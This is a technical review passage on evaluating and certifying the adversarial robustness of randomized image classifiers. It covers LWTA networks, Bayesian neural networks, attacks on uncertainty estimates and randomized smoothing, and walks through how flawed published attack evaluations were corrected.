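**Fixed draws.** The evaluator fixes the Gumbel noise for every block and gives it to the attacker, as in the fixed-noise tests on diffusion purifiers. On average, this deterministic network should be as accurate on unaltered images as the original with a single draw. If its robust accuracy falls to around the ReLU network's 55.78%, training with sampled winners hasn't made the network robust without secret draws. If it stays near 80% under strong attacks, the network is robust even when the attacker knows the draws.

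The attacker still needs relaxed gradients in this test. Square Attack would be much more informative here than on the original network, because fresh draws would no longer interfere with its comparisons. The evaluator should repeat the test with several sets of noise, in case one produces an unusually weak or strong network.

**Mean activations.** The evaluator replaces each unit's random output with its average, which is the unit's winning probability times its response. A block with responses (3, 2) then always outputs about (2.19, 0.54). These averages change smoothly with the image, and differentiating them accounts for changes in the winning probabilities. In the earlier example with these responses, this gives the correct gradient of −0.252 without sampling.

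With several layers, the network with mean activations only approximates the mean prediction, as VIB's mean mode does. But an attacker can still use it to find altered images and then submit them to the network that samples. If the images fool the sampling network on most draws, that network isn't robust to them, however crude the approximation. If they don't, the attack may have failed because the approximation was poor, especially if the network with mean activations is much less accurate than the sampling network on unaltered images.

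The evaluator attacks the original network twice with the same number of steps, draws and restarts. The first attack treats the winners as fixed, which leaves out part of the gradient. The second estimates the full gradient using relaxed draws at several temperatures, but keeps the hard draws for the network's output. A much lower accuracy under the second attack would show that the missing part matters in practice. Both attacks should then run with more draws and more steps until accuracy stops falling.

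In a transferred attack, the attacker runs PGD on the ReLU version of the same WideResNet and submits the resulting images to the LWTA network, which avoids differentiating through random winners. On RobustBench, this kind of attack lowered the accuracy of a deterministic defence from 71.28% to 64.20%, using images prepared on the network that the defence was based on.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a random classifier with a different design. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random states and influence one another until their states become more consistent. Without adversarial training, the classifier kept 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the "rand" version of AutoAttack. Increasing PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered accuracy only from 79.80% to 76.10%, and accuracy was 81.81% under Square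 Attack. But images prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50, without knowledge of the oscillator network, lowered accuracy to 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may reduce it further. An LWTA network could likewise do well against averaged attacks but worse against transferred ones.

For all attacks on the original network, the evaluator should save the altered images and classify each one at least 100 times, with a fresh draw of the winning units each time. This matters particularly for the later LWTA paper, which used a single draw per answer. The evaluator should report both the average accuracy of single draws and the accuracy after averaging the logits across draws, because the defence allows either method.

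A check that takes even less compute is to raise ε to 0.5. Accuracy well above 10% at that setting would show that the attack is weak, as it did for VIB. Neither LWTA paper varies ε.

An evaluator could run several of these tests without training a network, because the precursor's repository includes all of its trained models with blocks of two. It includes only a few with blocks of four, because those "do not produce good results".

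## Are Bayesian networks with posteriors over weights any more robust?

A Bayesian neural network samples its weights at random, which makes its activations random too. The mean and spread of each unit's response follow from its inputs and weight distributions by a fixed formula, whereas VIB trains an encoder to compute them.

Researchers have also argued more fully that Bayesian networks are robust than they have for any other random classifier. They claim that averaging over the posterior protects a network even without training on altered images. The main theoretical support comes from *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) and a longer paper by the same group, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022).

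### Why the average gradient might vanish

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. Images of digits fill only a thin part of that space, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Carbone and colleagues treat this part as a smooth surface with fewer than 784 dimensions.

Suppose a network fits the data perfectly everywhere on the surface. Its loss is then zero across the surface, so any gradient must be perpendicular to the surface. The training images all lie on the surface, so they carry no information about slopes off it. For every network that fits the data and slopes upwards in some direction off the surface, another fits equally well and slopes downwards by the same amount. If the posterior gives both the same probability, their slopes cancel in the average.

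For example, suppose all the data lie on a horizontal line in a plane. At some point on the line, the correct class's score leads by 2, and moving a distance *t* vertically changes the lead to 2 + *ct*. The data never vary vertically, so they don't constrain the slope *c*. If the prior for *c* is a standard normal distribution, so is the posterior. A typical draw of *c* has a magnitude of about 1, but the average of *c* is zero.

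In general, if *f*(*x*, *w*) is the output of a network with weights *w* drawn from the posterior *p*(*w*|*D*), and ∇<sup>⊥</sup> is the part of the gradient that points off the surface, the theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w|D)}\big[\nabla_x^{\perp} f(x,w)\big]=0 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ on the surface.}$$

The 2020 paper presented this result as a theorem, but Bortolussi and colleagues describe that earlier version as a conjecture. The 2020 paper showed that a network with the opposite slope always exists, but the slopes cancel only if the posterior also gives them equal probability.

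Their proof relies on the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network behaves like a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average prediction has a convenient formula. That prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new image *x* and each training image *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the similarities depend only on dot products. Suppose the surface is a flat subspace and *v* is a direction of length 1 at right angles to it. Then

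$$(x+tv)\cdot x_i = x\cdot x_i,\qquad (x+tv)\cdot(x+tv)=x\cdot x+t^2.$$

Moving off the surface leaves the first product unchanged and changes the second only by *t*², which has zero slope at *t* = 0. The average prediction therefore has zero slope at the surface in the direction leading off it.

### What the theorem does not cover

No real network is infinitely wide, and photographs do not lie on a flat subspace. Bortolussi and colleagues still expect slopes to cancel approximately where the surface is nearly flat around an image, because the prediction often depends only on nearby training images. The theorem also requires the exact posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method, comes closest to it but takes too much computation for large networks. Variational inference takes less computation, but it fits a simpler distribution that the theorem does not cover.

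Their experiment on a small artificial problem shows partial cancellation. The data lay on a line in a plane, and each network had 512 hidden units. The average slope off the line was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC networks, depending on the assumed noise in the data, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. Along the line, both kinds had an average slope above 1. A classifier that makes mistakes on the surface can also have a useful gradient along it, and the theorem doesn't show that this gradient cancels.

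The cancellation also applies only to the average over draws. In the example with the horizontal line, an attacker who moves the image up by 2 changes the lead to 2 + 2*c*, which is negative whenever *c* is below −1. A classifier that uses a single draw is then wrong 16% of the time, even though the attacker used no gradient. The mean prediction stays correct however far the image moves vertically, because the average lead is still 2. But this follows from the example's simple form, and the theorem does not establish it for networks in general.

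Also, the average slope is guaranteed to be zero only on the surface itself. In the example, the average loss is lowest on the line and rises on either side of it. An attack that starts exactly on the line gets a gradient of zero, but PGD usually starts from a random point within the allowed distance, where there is a slope to follow. Even a very small gradient can be enough, since FGSM and PGD use only its signs, as both papers acknowledge. Bortolussi and colleagues also state that the theorem guarantees protection only against attacks that use gradients.

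The argument does not apply to VIB or LWTA classifiers with a single trained set of weights. Their draws differ only in the activations, and their training objectives do not make slopes off the surface cancel between draws.

### Three errors in the evaluations

Carbone and colleagues tested their networks on 500 images with an ε of 0.1, averaging gradients over 250 draws. On MNIST, the HMC network kept 96.0% accuracy under FGSM and 97.0% under PGD. A variational network kept 93.6% and 93.8%.

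They also tried moving every pixel by ε in a random direction, which lowered the HMC network's accuracy to 85.0%. FGSM and PGD lowered it less, and they took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished. The result also means that the network's robust accuracy was at most 85.0%, 12 points below its accuracy under PGD. On FashionMNIST, random changes lowered a variational network's accuracy to 74.4%, while PGD lowered it only to 91.6%.

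As further evidence, both papers show that the average gradient shrinks as the number of draws grows. But this would happen in any random network, because averaging removes the random part of the gradient. Averaging also makes the attack stronger.

Feng and colleagues examined the released code for these experiments and for several other Bayesian defences, and found that the attack applied the softmax function twice in every case. A Bayesian network averages class probabilities over its draws, so its output has already gone through softmax. Standard attack software is written to take logits, so it applies softmax again. With ten classes, this second softmax turns a 100% prediction for one class into 23%, and gives each of the others 8.5%. The loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46, no matter how wrong the network is, which weakens the attack.

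The code for the vanishing-gradient experiments also averaged the gradients of separate losses instead of taking the gradient of the mean prediction's loss. The networks' logits were so large that numerical errors made the gradient exactly zero for many images. Since the sign of zero is zero, a step of FGSM or PGD leaves such an image unchanged. This would explain why the HMC network was about as accurate under attack as on unaltered digits, for which Feng and colleagues measured 95.89% accuracy, and why random changes reduced its accuracy more than the attacks did. To fix the problem, Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

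A third defence, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a penalty to the training objective. Its evaluation computed each gradient on a single sampled network instead of the mean prediction. It also used a PGD step size of at least 10,000, although no pixel could move by more than 0.3. Every step therefore pushed the pixels to the edge of their permitted range, so the attack could not make small adjustments. The table shows accuracy on MNIST before and after Feng and colleagues corrected the attacks.

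| Network | FGSM, original | FGSM, corrected | PGD, original | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |
| Variational with penalty, ε = 0.16 | 44.23% | 24.04% | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| Variational with penalty, ε = 0.3 | 25.30% | 8.63% | 3.64% | 0.04% |

The first two rows overstate the effect of the errors, because the original attacks used an ε of 0.1 and the corrected ones used 0.3. The last two rows compare attacks at the same distance.

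The effect of a corrected attack at 0.1 on the HMC network is less clear. In their later paper, Bortolussi and colleagues attacked different, smaller networks at that distance. Under PGD, accuracy was 86.4% for HMC, 50.8% for variational inference and 33.4% for an ordinary network. HMC's advantage is still large, though these accuracies are lower than the original ones. On their own networks, Feng and colleagues found no marked advantage for Bayesian methods at smaller distances. Running the corrected attack on the later HMC network would show how much of its advantage is real.

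Bortolussi and colleagues also found the query attack ZOO much less effective on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones. This is weak evidence for robustness, because ZOO measures how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and even slight random noise can hide those responses. If each query used fresh weights, the variation between draws could have hidden them too.

### Bayesian networks under a corrected attack

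Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks with four methods: HMC, dropout that stays on at test time, variational inference over the weights, and a newer form of variational inference over the functions the network can compute. Their PGD attack took 40 steps, with ten draws per step, to raise the loss of the mean prediction. They scored each altered image with 100 draws. The table shows accuracy for a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε at 0.3 and for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255.

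| Training method | MNIST, unaltered | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.34% | 37.18% | 1.10% | 93.46% | 23.95% | 4.74% |
| HMC | 99.26% | 21.44% | 0.57% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Dropout | 99.39% | 10.19% | 0.52% | 94.12% | 26.45% | 4.23% |
| Variational, weights | 99.21% | 2.60% | 0.64% | 94.75% | 37.17% | 5.25% |
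| Variational, functions | 99.27% | 41.94% | 0.60% | 93.48% | 43.85% | 5.18% |

On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian networks appear up to 20 points more robust than the ordinary one under FGSM, but the differences disappear under PGD. Feng and colleagues did not try to reduce accuracy to zero, though they think it possible, and they saw no need to use AutoAttack.

Ten draws per step were enough, far fewer than attackers have needed against some other random defences. This fits the rough variance estimate for Däubener and Fischer's Bayesian network, which implies that an attacker who averages ten draws makes about 88% as much progress per step as one with unlimited draws.

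Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains the published results, but not the theorem itself. A poor approximation to the posterior doesn't seem to be the main reason real networks are less robust than the theorem predicts, since the HMC networks were no more accurate under PGD than the variational ones. The remaining possible reasons are finite width, limited data, the curvature of the surface and the difference between a small gradient and a zero one. HMC networks with more than about 100,000 parameters remain untested, because training them would take a supercomputer.

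### Recommendations for evaluators

From these errors, Feng and colleagues drew up seven recommendations for evaluating Bayesian networks:

1. Use the strongest attack that suits the network. For a random network, this usually means raising the loss of the mean prediction.
2. Check that the attack applies softmax only once.
3. Put normalisation layers in test mode, but leave random parts such as dropout switched on.
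4. Watch the gradients during the attack and make sure they do not drop to zero.
5. Increase ε to see whether the attack ever succeeds. If it succeeds only then, look for gradient masking. If it never does, attack a deterministic network built from the posterior's parameters or from a few fixed draws.
6. If PGD fails, try a stronger suite such as AutoAttack.
7. Design the attack for everything the system does, including its estimates of uncertainty.

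Most of this applies directly to sampled activations. Alemi and colleagues averaged class probabilities over draws in their VIB classifier, so anyone who attacks it with standard software could easily apply softmax twice. The LWTA networks average logits, which makes the mistake less likely.

### Attacks on uncertainty

A Bayesian network can also abstain when its prediction is uncertain. If adversarial examples made predictions differ across weight samples, the defender could detect them from that variation without having to classify them correctly.

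The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the mean prediction splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y|x,w)]\big)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y|x,w))\big]}_{\text{within draws}}+\underbrace{I(y;w)}_{\text{between draws}}.$$

Suppose one draw gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives 0.1 and 0.9. The mean is 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.69. Each draw has an entropy of 0.33, so the remaining 0.37 comes from their disagreement. If both draws had given 0.5 and 0.5, the entropy of the mean would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement.

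Smith and Gal reported in 2018 that uncertainty from disagreement helped a dropout network detect altered photographs of cats and dogs. Feng and colleagues traced this result to errors in the code. The code applied softmax twice and left the normalisation layers in training mode, so these layers used statistics that differed between the groups of images. It also cut off pixel values at 1 in the ordinary noisy images used for comparison, although those values ran from 0 to 255. This made the noisy images nearly identical and the network unusually certain about them. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, uncertainty detected altered images no better than chance.

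PGD's gradients were still fairly small on this network, so the researchers designed another attack that began with dropout switched off. They altered the images to fool the deterministic network, then took 40 more steps with dropout on to lower the network's uncertainty. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector also failed. An attacker could use the same approach on a VIB classifier, starting in mean mode, or on an LWTA network, starting with mean activations.

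Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage attack called PGD+ for their own networks. It takes 40 steps to make the mean prediction wrong, then 40 more to lower the total uncertainty while staying within the allowed distance of the original image. It doesn't need the correct label because it uses the network's answer to the original image.

Feng and colleagues tested detection on equal numbers of unaltered and altered images. They rejected the images with the most uncertain predictions, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies every unaltered image correctly and every altered one incorrectly, rejecting at random gives a score of 50%. They put the best and worst possible scores in this case at 87.5% and 12.5%, assuming that accuracy changes linearly with the rejection rate. The exact values are closer to 85% and 15%.

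| Training method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.16% | 60.16% | not tested | not tested |
| Dropout | 24.58% | 27.33% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
| Variational, weights | 35.28% | 20.28% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| Variational, functions | 38.79% | 17.52% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

With every method except HMC, the networks mostly rejected the unaltered images and kept the altered ones. Even ordinary PGD caused this, although it does not target uncertainty. Raising the loss can push an image so far into the wrong class that the network becomes more certain about it than about an unaltered image. HMC kept some ability to detect altered digits on MNIST, but its score on FashionMNIST under PGD+ was 41.30%, worse than random rejection.

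An attacker can also disguise images that belong to none of the network's classes. Feng and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 networks equal numbers of ordinary test images and photographs of house numbers, which the networks should reject. They then altered only the house-number photographs to reduce the networks' uncertainty about them. The scores fell from 77–81% to about 15%, the worst possible.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed a more general method. Their attacker chooses any quantity that is an average over the network's predictions, such as the expected price of a product, and moves it towards a target *G*. If μ(*x*′) is the average for the altered input, the attacker lowers (μ(*x*′) − *G*)², whose gradient is

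$$2\,\big(\mu(x')-G\big)\,\nabla\mu(x').$$

Both factors are averages that the attacker has to estimate. Using the same draws for both would correlate their errors and bias the product, so Arce and colleagues use separate draws for each. The estimate of ∇μ includes the score-function term.

Arce and colleagues' other attack tries to change the whole predictive distribution to one the attacker chooses. If that distribution puts all its probability on one wrong class, the attack lowers the loss of the mean prediction for that class. The gradient is a ratio of two averages, so an estimate from any fixed number of draws is biased. They remove the bias with a correction based on a random number of draws, usually small but occasionally very large.

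They tried both attacks on a variational network with two layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST, with images of letters as unfamiliar inputs. They limited the total length of each change to 0.5. At that limit, raising the entropy of digits made the network almost useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but it also nearly removed the difference.

In another experiment, the attacker did not know the parameters or architecture of the target network, which predicted a wine's quality from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker tried to change the measurements to raise the wine's expected quality from about 1.4 to 3. An attacker who trained a Bayesian network with a different architecture on the same data did almost as well as one who knew everything about the target. With only a third of the training data, the attacker missed 3 by 0.73 on average.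 The network had only three hidden neurons, so this result may not hold for image classifiers, but it shows that an attacker doesn't always need the defender's posterior.

### Adversarial training with a posterior

Bayesian networks can also be trained on altered images. Feng and colleagues review several attempts, starting with Adv-BNN in 2018, whose designers hoped that random weights would strengthen adversarial training. A year later, Zimmermann showed that its robustness fell considerably when the attacker averaged gradients over draws, and the remaining robustness may have come from the adversarial training alone. In 2022, another group found that this kind of training can make a Bayesian network's posterior collapse, so that the draws hardly differ, and changed the objective to prevent it. Wicker and colleagues had meanwhile trained Bayesian networks for certified robustness. Their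 code also applied softmax twice and averaged gradients. Under their attack, an HMC network kept 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST at an ε of 0.1, whereas Feng and colleagues would expect about 6% under a correct attack.

Feng and colleagues also object that these methods are no longer Bayesian inference. Variational inference approximates the posterior for a fixed dataset. If the training images change along with the weights, the fitted distribution no longer approximates the original model's posterior, and its uncertainty estimates lose their usual meaning.

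Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, try to solve this by including the attacker in the model. They describe the attacker by a distribution *p*(*x*′|*x*, θ) over altered images *x*′, which can depend on the network's weights θ. For training, they assume that the label comes from an altered image that nobody observed. The probability of a label is then an average over possible attacks:

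$$p(y|x,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(x'|x,\theta)}\big[p(y|x',\theta)\big].$$

The data stay fixed and the altered images become unknown quantities in the model, so the posterior is well defined. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one attack, known with certainty, and one set of weights. In practice, the method replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of the logarithms, which is easier to compute but is only a lower bound on the original quantity.

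They also propose a defence for an ordinary Bayesian network at test time. For every training image, it estimates how likely an attacker would be to turn that image into the submitted one. It then averages the network's predictions on the training images, giving the most weight to the most likely ones. This requires access to the whole training set and a formula for the attacker's probabilities, and no such formula exists for most realistic attacks.

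The table shows accuracy on MNIST when the total length of the change is at most 2. PGD took 50 steps. All the defences in the middle four rows were trained on a mixture of altered and unaltered images.

| Defence | Unaltered | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training, one-step attack | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| One-step attack with random noise added | 96% | 67% | 84% |
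| Mixture of several random attacks | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Attacks from a second trained network | 96% | 60% | 83% |
| Averaging over training images | 89% | 81% | 84% |

Adding noise to the one-step attack raised accuracy under PGD from 14% to 67%, a large effect for such a small change. But the usual baseline is adversarial training with PGD, which is stronger than the version in the second row. The results don't show whether modelling the attacker as random would still improve on that baseline.

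PGD+ looks much weaker than PGD here because it uses only 25 of its 50 steps to make the answer wrong and the other 25 to target entropy. The 81% in the last row is good evidence of robustness only if the attack's gradients accounted for the averaging over training images. If the attacker targeted only the underlying network, a better attack might lower it a lot. These results are also on MNIST, and Feng and colleagues point out that many defences that work on MNIST fail on harder images.

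## When can random activations guarantee robustness?

An attack can only give an upper bound on robustness. A guarantee must cover every allowed change to the image, including changes that no known attack would find. For a classifier with a latent layer, one way to guarantee robustness is to limit how far an attacker can move the latent posterior.

### A limit on every attack

In a VIB classifier, the decoder receives only the sampled activations *z*, so an attacker can influence its output only by changing the distribution of *z*. The mean prediction for an image *x* is the average of *p*(*y*|*z*), the probability the decoder gives to class *y*, over the latent posterior *q*(*z*|*x*). Changing *x* to *x*′ replaces *q*(*z*|*x*) with *q*(*z*|*x*′) and leaves *p*(*y*|*z*) unchanged.

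The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The attacker would do the most damage if the decoder gave the correct class a probability of 1 wherever the original posterior is the denser of the two, and 0 everywhere else. Even then, the mean prediction would fall by exactly the total variation distance. So for every decoder and every class,

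$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x')}[p(y|z)]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z|x)}[p(y|z)]\Big|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}\big(q(z|x),q(z|x')\big).$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, the information-theory result that processing can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. It holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, as long as they don't know the next draw.

If both posteriors are bell curves of the same width σ, and the attacker has moved the mean by *d*, the distance is

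$$\mathrm{TV}=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)-1,$$

where Φ(*t*) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below *t*. With σ = 1, a shift of 0.5 gives 0.197. A class with a mean probability of 0.75 then keeps at least 0.553, so it stays above one half and remains the top class. A shift of 4 gives 0.954, which guarantees nothing, because the same class could fall to zero. When there are several activations, *d* is the straight-line length of the shift across all of them. A shift of only 0.25 in each of the 256 activations in the MNIST version of VIB adds up to a *d* of 4.

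*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* proves that if no allowed change to the input moves the distribution of answers by more than a given amount, an attack can raise the error rate of single draws by at most that amount. It also proves that the most probable class stays the same if its lead over the second is at least twice that amount. For example, with a bound of 0.197, a class with probability 0.55 stays the most probable if the next class has probability 0.10.

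The bound is loose when the classifier is nearly always right. If 1% of draws are wrong on the original image, adding 0.197 gives a maximum error rate of 20.7% after a shift of 0.5. The same paper has a second bound, based on the Rényi divergence, which multiplies the original error instead of adding to it and gives a maximum of 4.0% for this shift. The exact worst case for equal-width Gaussians is 3.4%.

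### Why a learned posterior is not enough

All of this depends on *d*, which the encoder determines. If training lets the encoder map two nearly identical images to means that are far apart, the noise no longer hides the difference between them.

The KL penalty in VIB does not prevent this. Means of 2 and −2 are 4 apart, which gives a bound of 0.954. Each mean has a penalty of 2 units, which adds only 0.002 to the loss when β is 0.001. Training also applies the penalty only to training images.

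Suppose, though, that every possible image had a KL penalty of at most *K* nats. The KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance, so each posterior would lie within √(*K*/2) of the distribution that all images share, and any two posteriors would lie within √(2*K*) of each other. Keeping the distance between two posteriors below 0.25 this way would require a *K* of about 0.03 nats. But telling ten digits apart takes 2.3 nats (3.3 bits) on average, so a bottleneck tight enough to guarantee robustness through its KL term alone would be far too tight to classify digits.

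An attacker can also change the posterior's standard deviation. In the earlier example with a mean of 1.5, raising it from 1 to 3 lowered the share of correct draws from 93% to 69%. The total variation distance between those two bell curves is 0.48, so a different decoder could have lost 48 percentage points, twice as many. The conditional entropy bottleneck prevents this by fixing the standard deviation at 1, but its penalty doesn't depend on the distance between class centres, so it doesn't limit *d* either.

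### Winner sampling

When an attacker lowers a unit's winning probability in a block of two from 0.731 to 0.450, the total variation distance between the two distributions of the winner is 0.281. Across 100 independent blocks that all shift this way, the distance rises above 0.98. The first unit wins in about 73 blocks on the original image and 45 on the altered one, give or take 5, so counting the wins would distinguish the two images almost every time.

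Small changes in probability also add up. Raising the probability for each of the 1,024 choices in a 32-by-32 convolutional map from 0.50 to 0.51 shifts their joint distribution by a total variation distance of about 0.25.

LWTA networks have a more basic problem, because the winner passes on its response, which changes with the image. The block in this example outputs (1, 0) or (0, 0) for the original image, and (0.4, 0) or (0, 0.6) for the altered one. The two images have no possible output in common, so the total variation distance between their output distributions is 1, even for a single block. The random choice of winner therefore can't guarantee robustness by itself. A guarantee would also require limiting how much the network's output can change while the winners stay the same, which is as hard as certifying an ordinary network.

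### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the image before any learned layer. The distance between the distributions of the noisy original image and the noisy attacked image then depends only on the noise and on how much the attacker changed the image. By the data-processing inequality, no network that follows can increase that distance.

*Position* (2025), a paper that questions how much such certificates contribute to security, traces the method to Lécuyer and colleagues (2019). They derived their guarantee from differential privacy, a theory that limits what published statistics can reveal about any one person. Later that year, Cohen and colleagues worked out the exact worst case for Gaussian noise, and this approach has performed best. If the top class wins at least a share *p*<sub>A</sub> of the noisy copies and no other class wins more than *p*<sub>B</sub>, the answer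 cannot change for any alteration of total length below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With σ = 0.5 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius *r* is 0.64.

Nobody can compute the shares exactly, so the defender estimates them by classifying many noisy copies and uses confidence limits. Even if the defender classifies 1,000 copies and they all agree, it can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the share *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises only to 3.81σ.

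The noise has to be large compared with the attack. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* reports CIFAR-10 networks with over 82% accuracy on unaltered images and guaranteed accuracy of 45% against changes of total length 0.5. By the total variation formula, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least 0.52 to guarantee that accuracy falls by at most 37 points. Each pixel value then receives noise about as large as the change the attacker may make to the whole image.

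The usual CIFAR-10 attack also allows changes much larger than a total length of 0.5. It can move all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives a change of length 1.74. The top class would have to win 99.97% of the noisy copies to certify robustness to a change of that length with σ = 0.5.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one stated. It is a lower bound on true robustness. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares its method with earlier ones by Lécuyer and colleagues, Teng and colleagues (2020) and Yang and colleagues (2020). The table shows the certified accuracy of the earlier methods. The radius limits the sum of the changes to all the pixel values.

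| Data, noise and method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Laplace, Lécuyer | 55.7% | 33.2% | 21.6% | 17.0% | 10.5% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace, Teng | 60.4% | 38.8% | 24.1% | 16.3% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, Yang | 69.8% | 59.4% | 50.3% | 43.7% | 31.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform, Yang, no noise in training | 10.2% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
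| ImageNet, Laplace, Lécuyer | 42.8% | 39.5% | 34.2% | 22.8% | 18.9% | 10.4% |

Without noise in training, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about what guessing would give. Smoothing guarantees stable answers for any network, but the answers are useful only if the network has learned to classify noisy images. The certified radii are also very small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total change of about 96, while the largest radius in the table is 3.

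The 2026 paper's own method avoids most of the sampling by treating the network as linear near each image and calculating how the noise passes through it. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing, at nearly ten times the speed. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the radius in one pass instead of using thousands of noisy evaluations, and reports nearly the same certified accuracy as sampling. A predicted radius is a guarantee only if the prediction's error is also bounded.

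Fixing a smoothed classifier's draws in advance gives each image one answer and one radius. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* has a theorem in which the number of draws needed grows with the logarithm of the number of the attacker's options. If an attacker can set each of 3,072 values to one of 17 levels, that logarithm is about 8,700, so a defender may still need thousands of draws.

### Noise inside the network

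*Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) analyses noise that a defender injects into the network when it classifies an image. It relates the amount of noise to robustness for noise drawn from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian.

If the noise is in a hidden layer, a guarantee against changes to the image also needs a limit on how much the earlier layers can increase distances. Suppose there are three earlier layers, and each can at most double the distance between two inputs. A change of length 0.5 to the image can then move the activations by up to 4, and with σ = 1 the total variation bound is 0.954. If no layer can increase distances at all, the activations move by at most 0.5 and the bound is 0.197. A VIB classifier could get a guarantee the same way if its designers fixed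 the noise level and limited how much its encoder can increase distances. This would probably lower accuracy somewhat, because the encoder could no longer move means far apart to reduce the effect of the noise.

### Certified Bayesian networks

An attacker can't move a posterior over weights, but every draw of the weights might still be fragile. Wicker and colleagues therefore asked, in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), what share of the networks in the posterior withstands every allowed change. For a set *T* of allowed inputs and a set *S* of safe outputs, the quantity is

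$$P_{\text{safe}}(T,S)=\Pr_{w}\big[f(x',w)\in S\ \text{ for every } x'\in T\big],$$

where *w* is a draw of the weights. A draw counts as safe only if no change works against it, so this measures robustness to an attacker who sees the weights before choosing the image. It is a stricter standard than the one for smoothing, where the noise stays secret.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the share can't be computed exactly for general networks, because they are nonlinear and too large. The method instead finds ranges of weights that are certainly safe and adds up their posterior probability. Suppose the correct class's lead is *w* times an input that the attacker can move between 1.9 and 2.1, and *w* has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Every weight between 0.2 and 2 is safe, because it gives a lead of at least 0.38. That range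 has a probability of 92.2%, which is a certified lower bound on the share. The true share is 97.7%, because every positive weight is safe.

In a network with many layers, the program passes such ranges from layer to layer, and they widen as they go. Ranges of a fixed width also cover less joint probability as the number of weights grows. A range of three standard deviations either side of the mean covers 99.7% of the probability for one weight, but only about 7% for 1,000 independent weights together. Wider ranges cover more probability but make the output ranges looser, so fewer of them are provably safe.

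Even when a high share of draws are safe, the mean prediction can be wrong, because it also depends on how confident the network is on each draw. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, bound the predictions directly. They work backwards through the layers, computing upper and lower limits that hold for every input in the allowed set. If the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. They report limits up to 10,000 times tighter than those of earlier methods.

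### Can a random classifier beat every deterministic one?

Other researchers have studied whether randomness can help at all when both the attacker and the defender play optimally. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot and colleagues proved that it can, under narrow conditions. Their theorem covers two-class problems in which the attacker chooses one fixed change for each image and is penalised either for every image they alter or for how far they move it. For any deterministic classifier, Pinot and colleagues construct a second one that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first. Choosing randomly between the two, with the first used most of the time, lowers the worst-case penalised error.

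A standard PGD evaluation does not penalize the attacker in this way. The paper describes a case that has a deterministic equilibrium without the penalty. The two classes are overlapping bell curves on a line, and the best boundary between them stays the same when the attacker pushes every point towards it. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the improvement.

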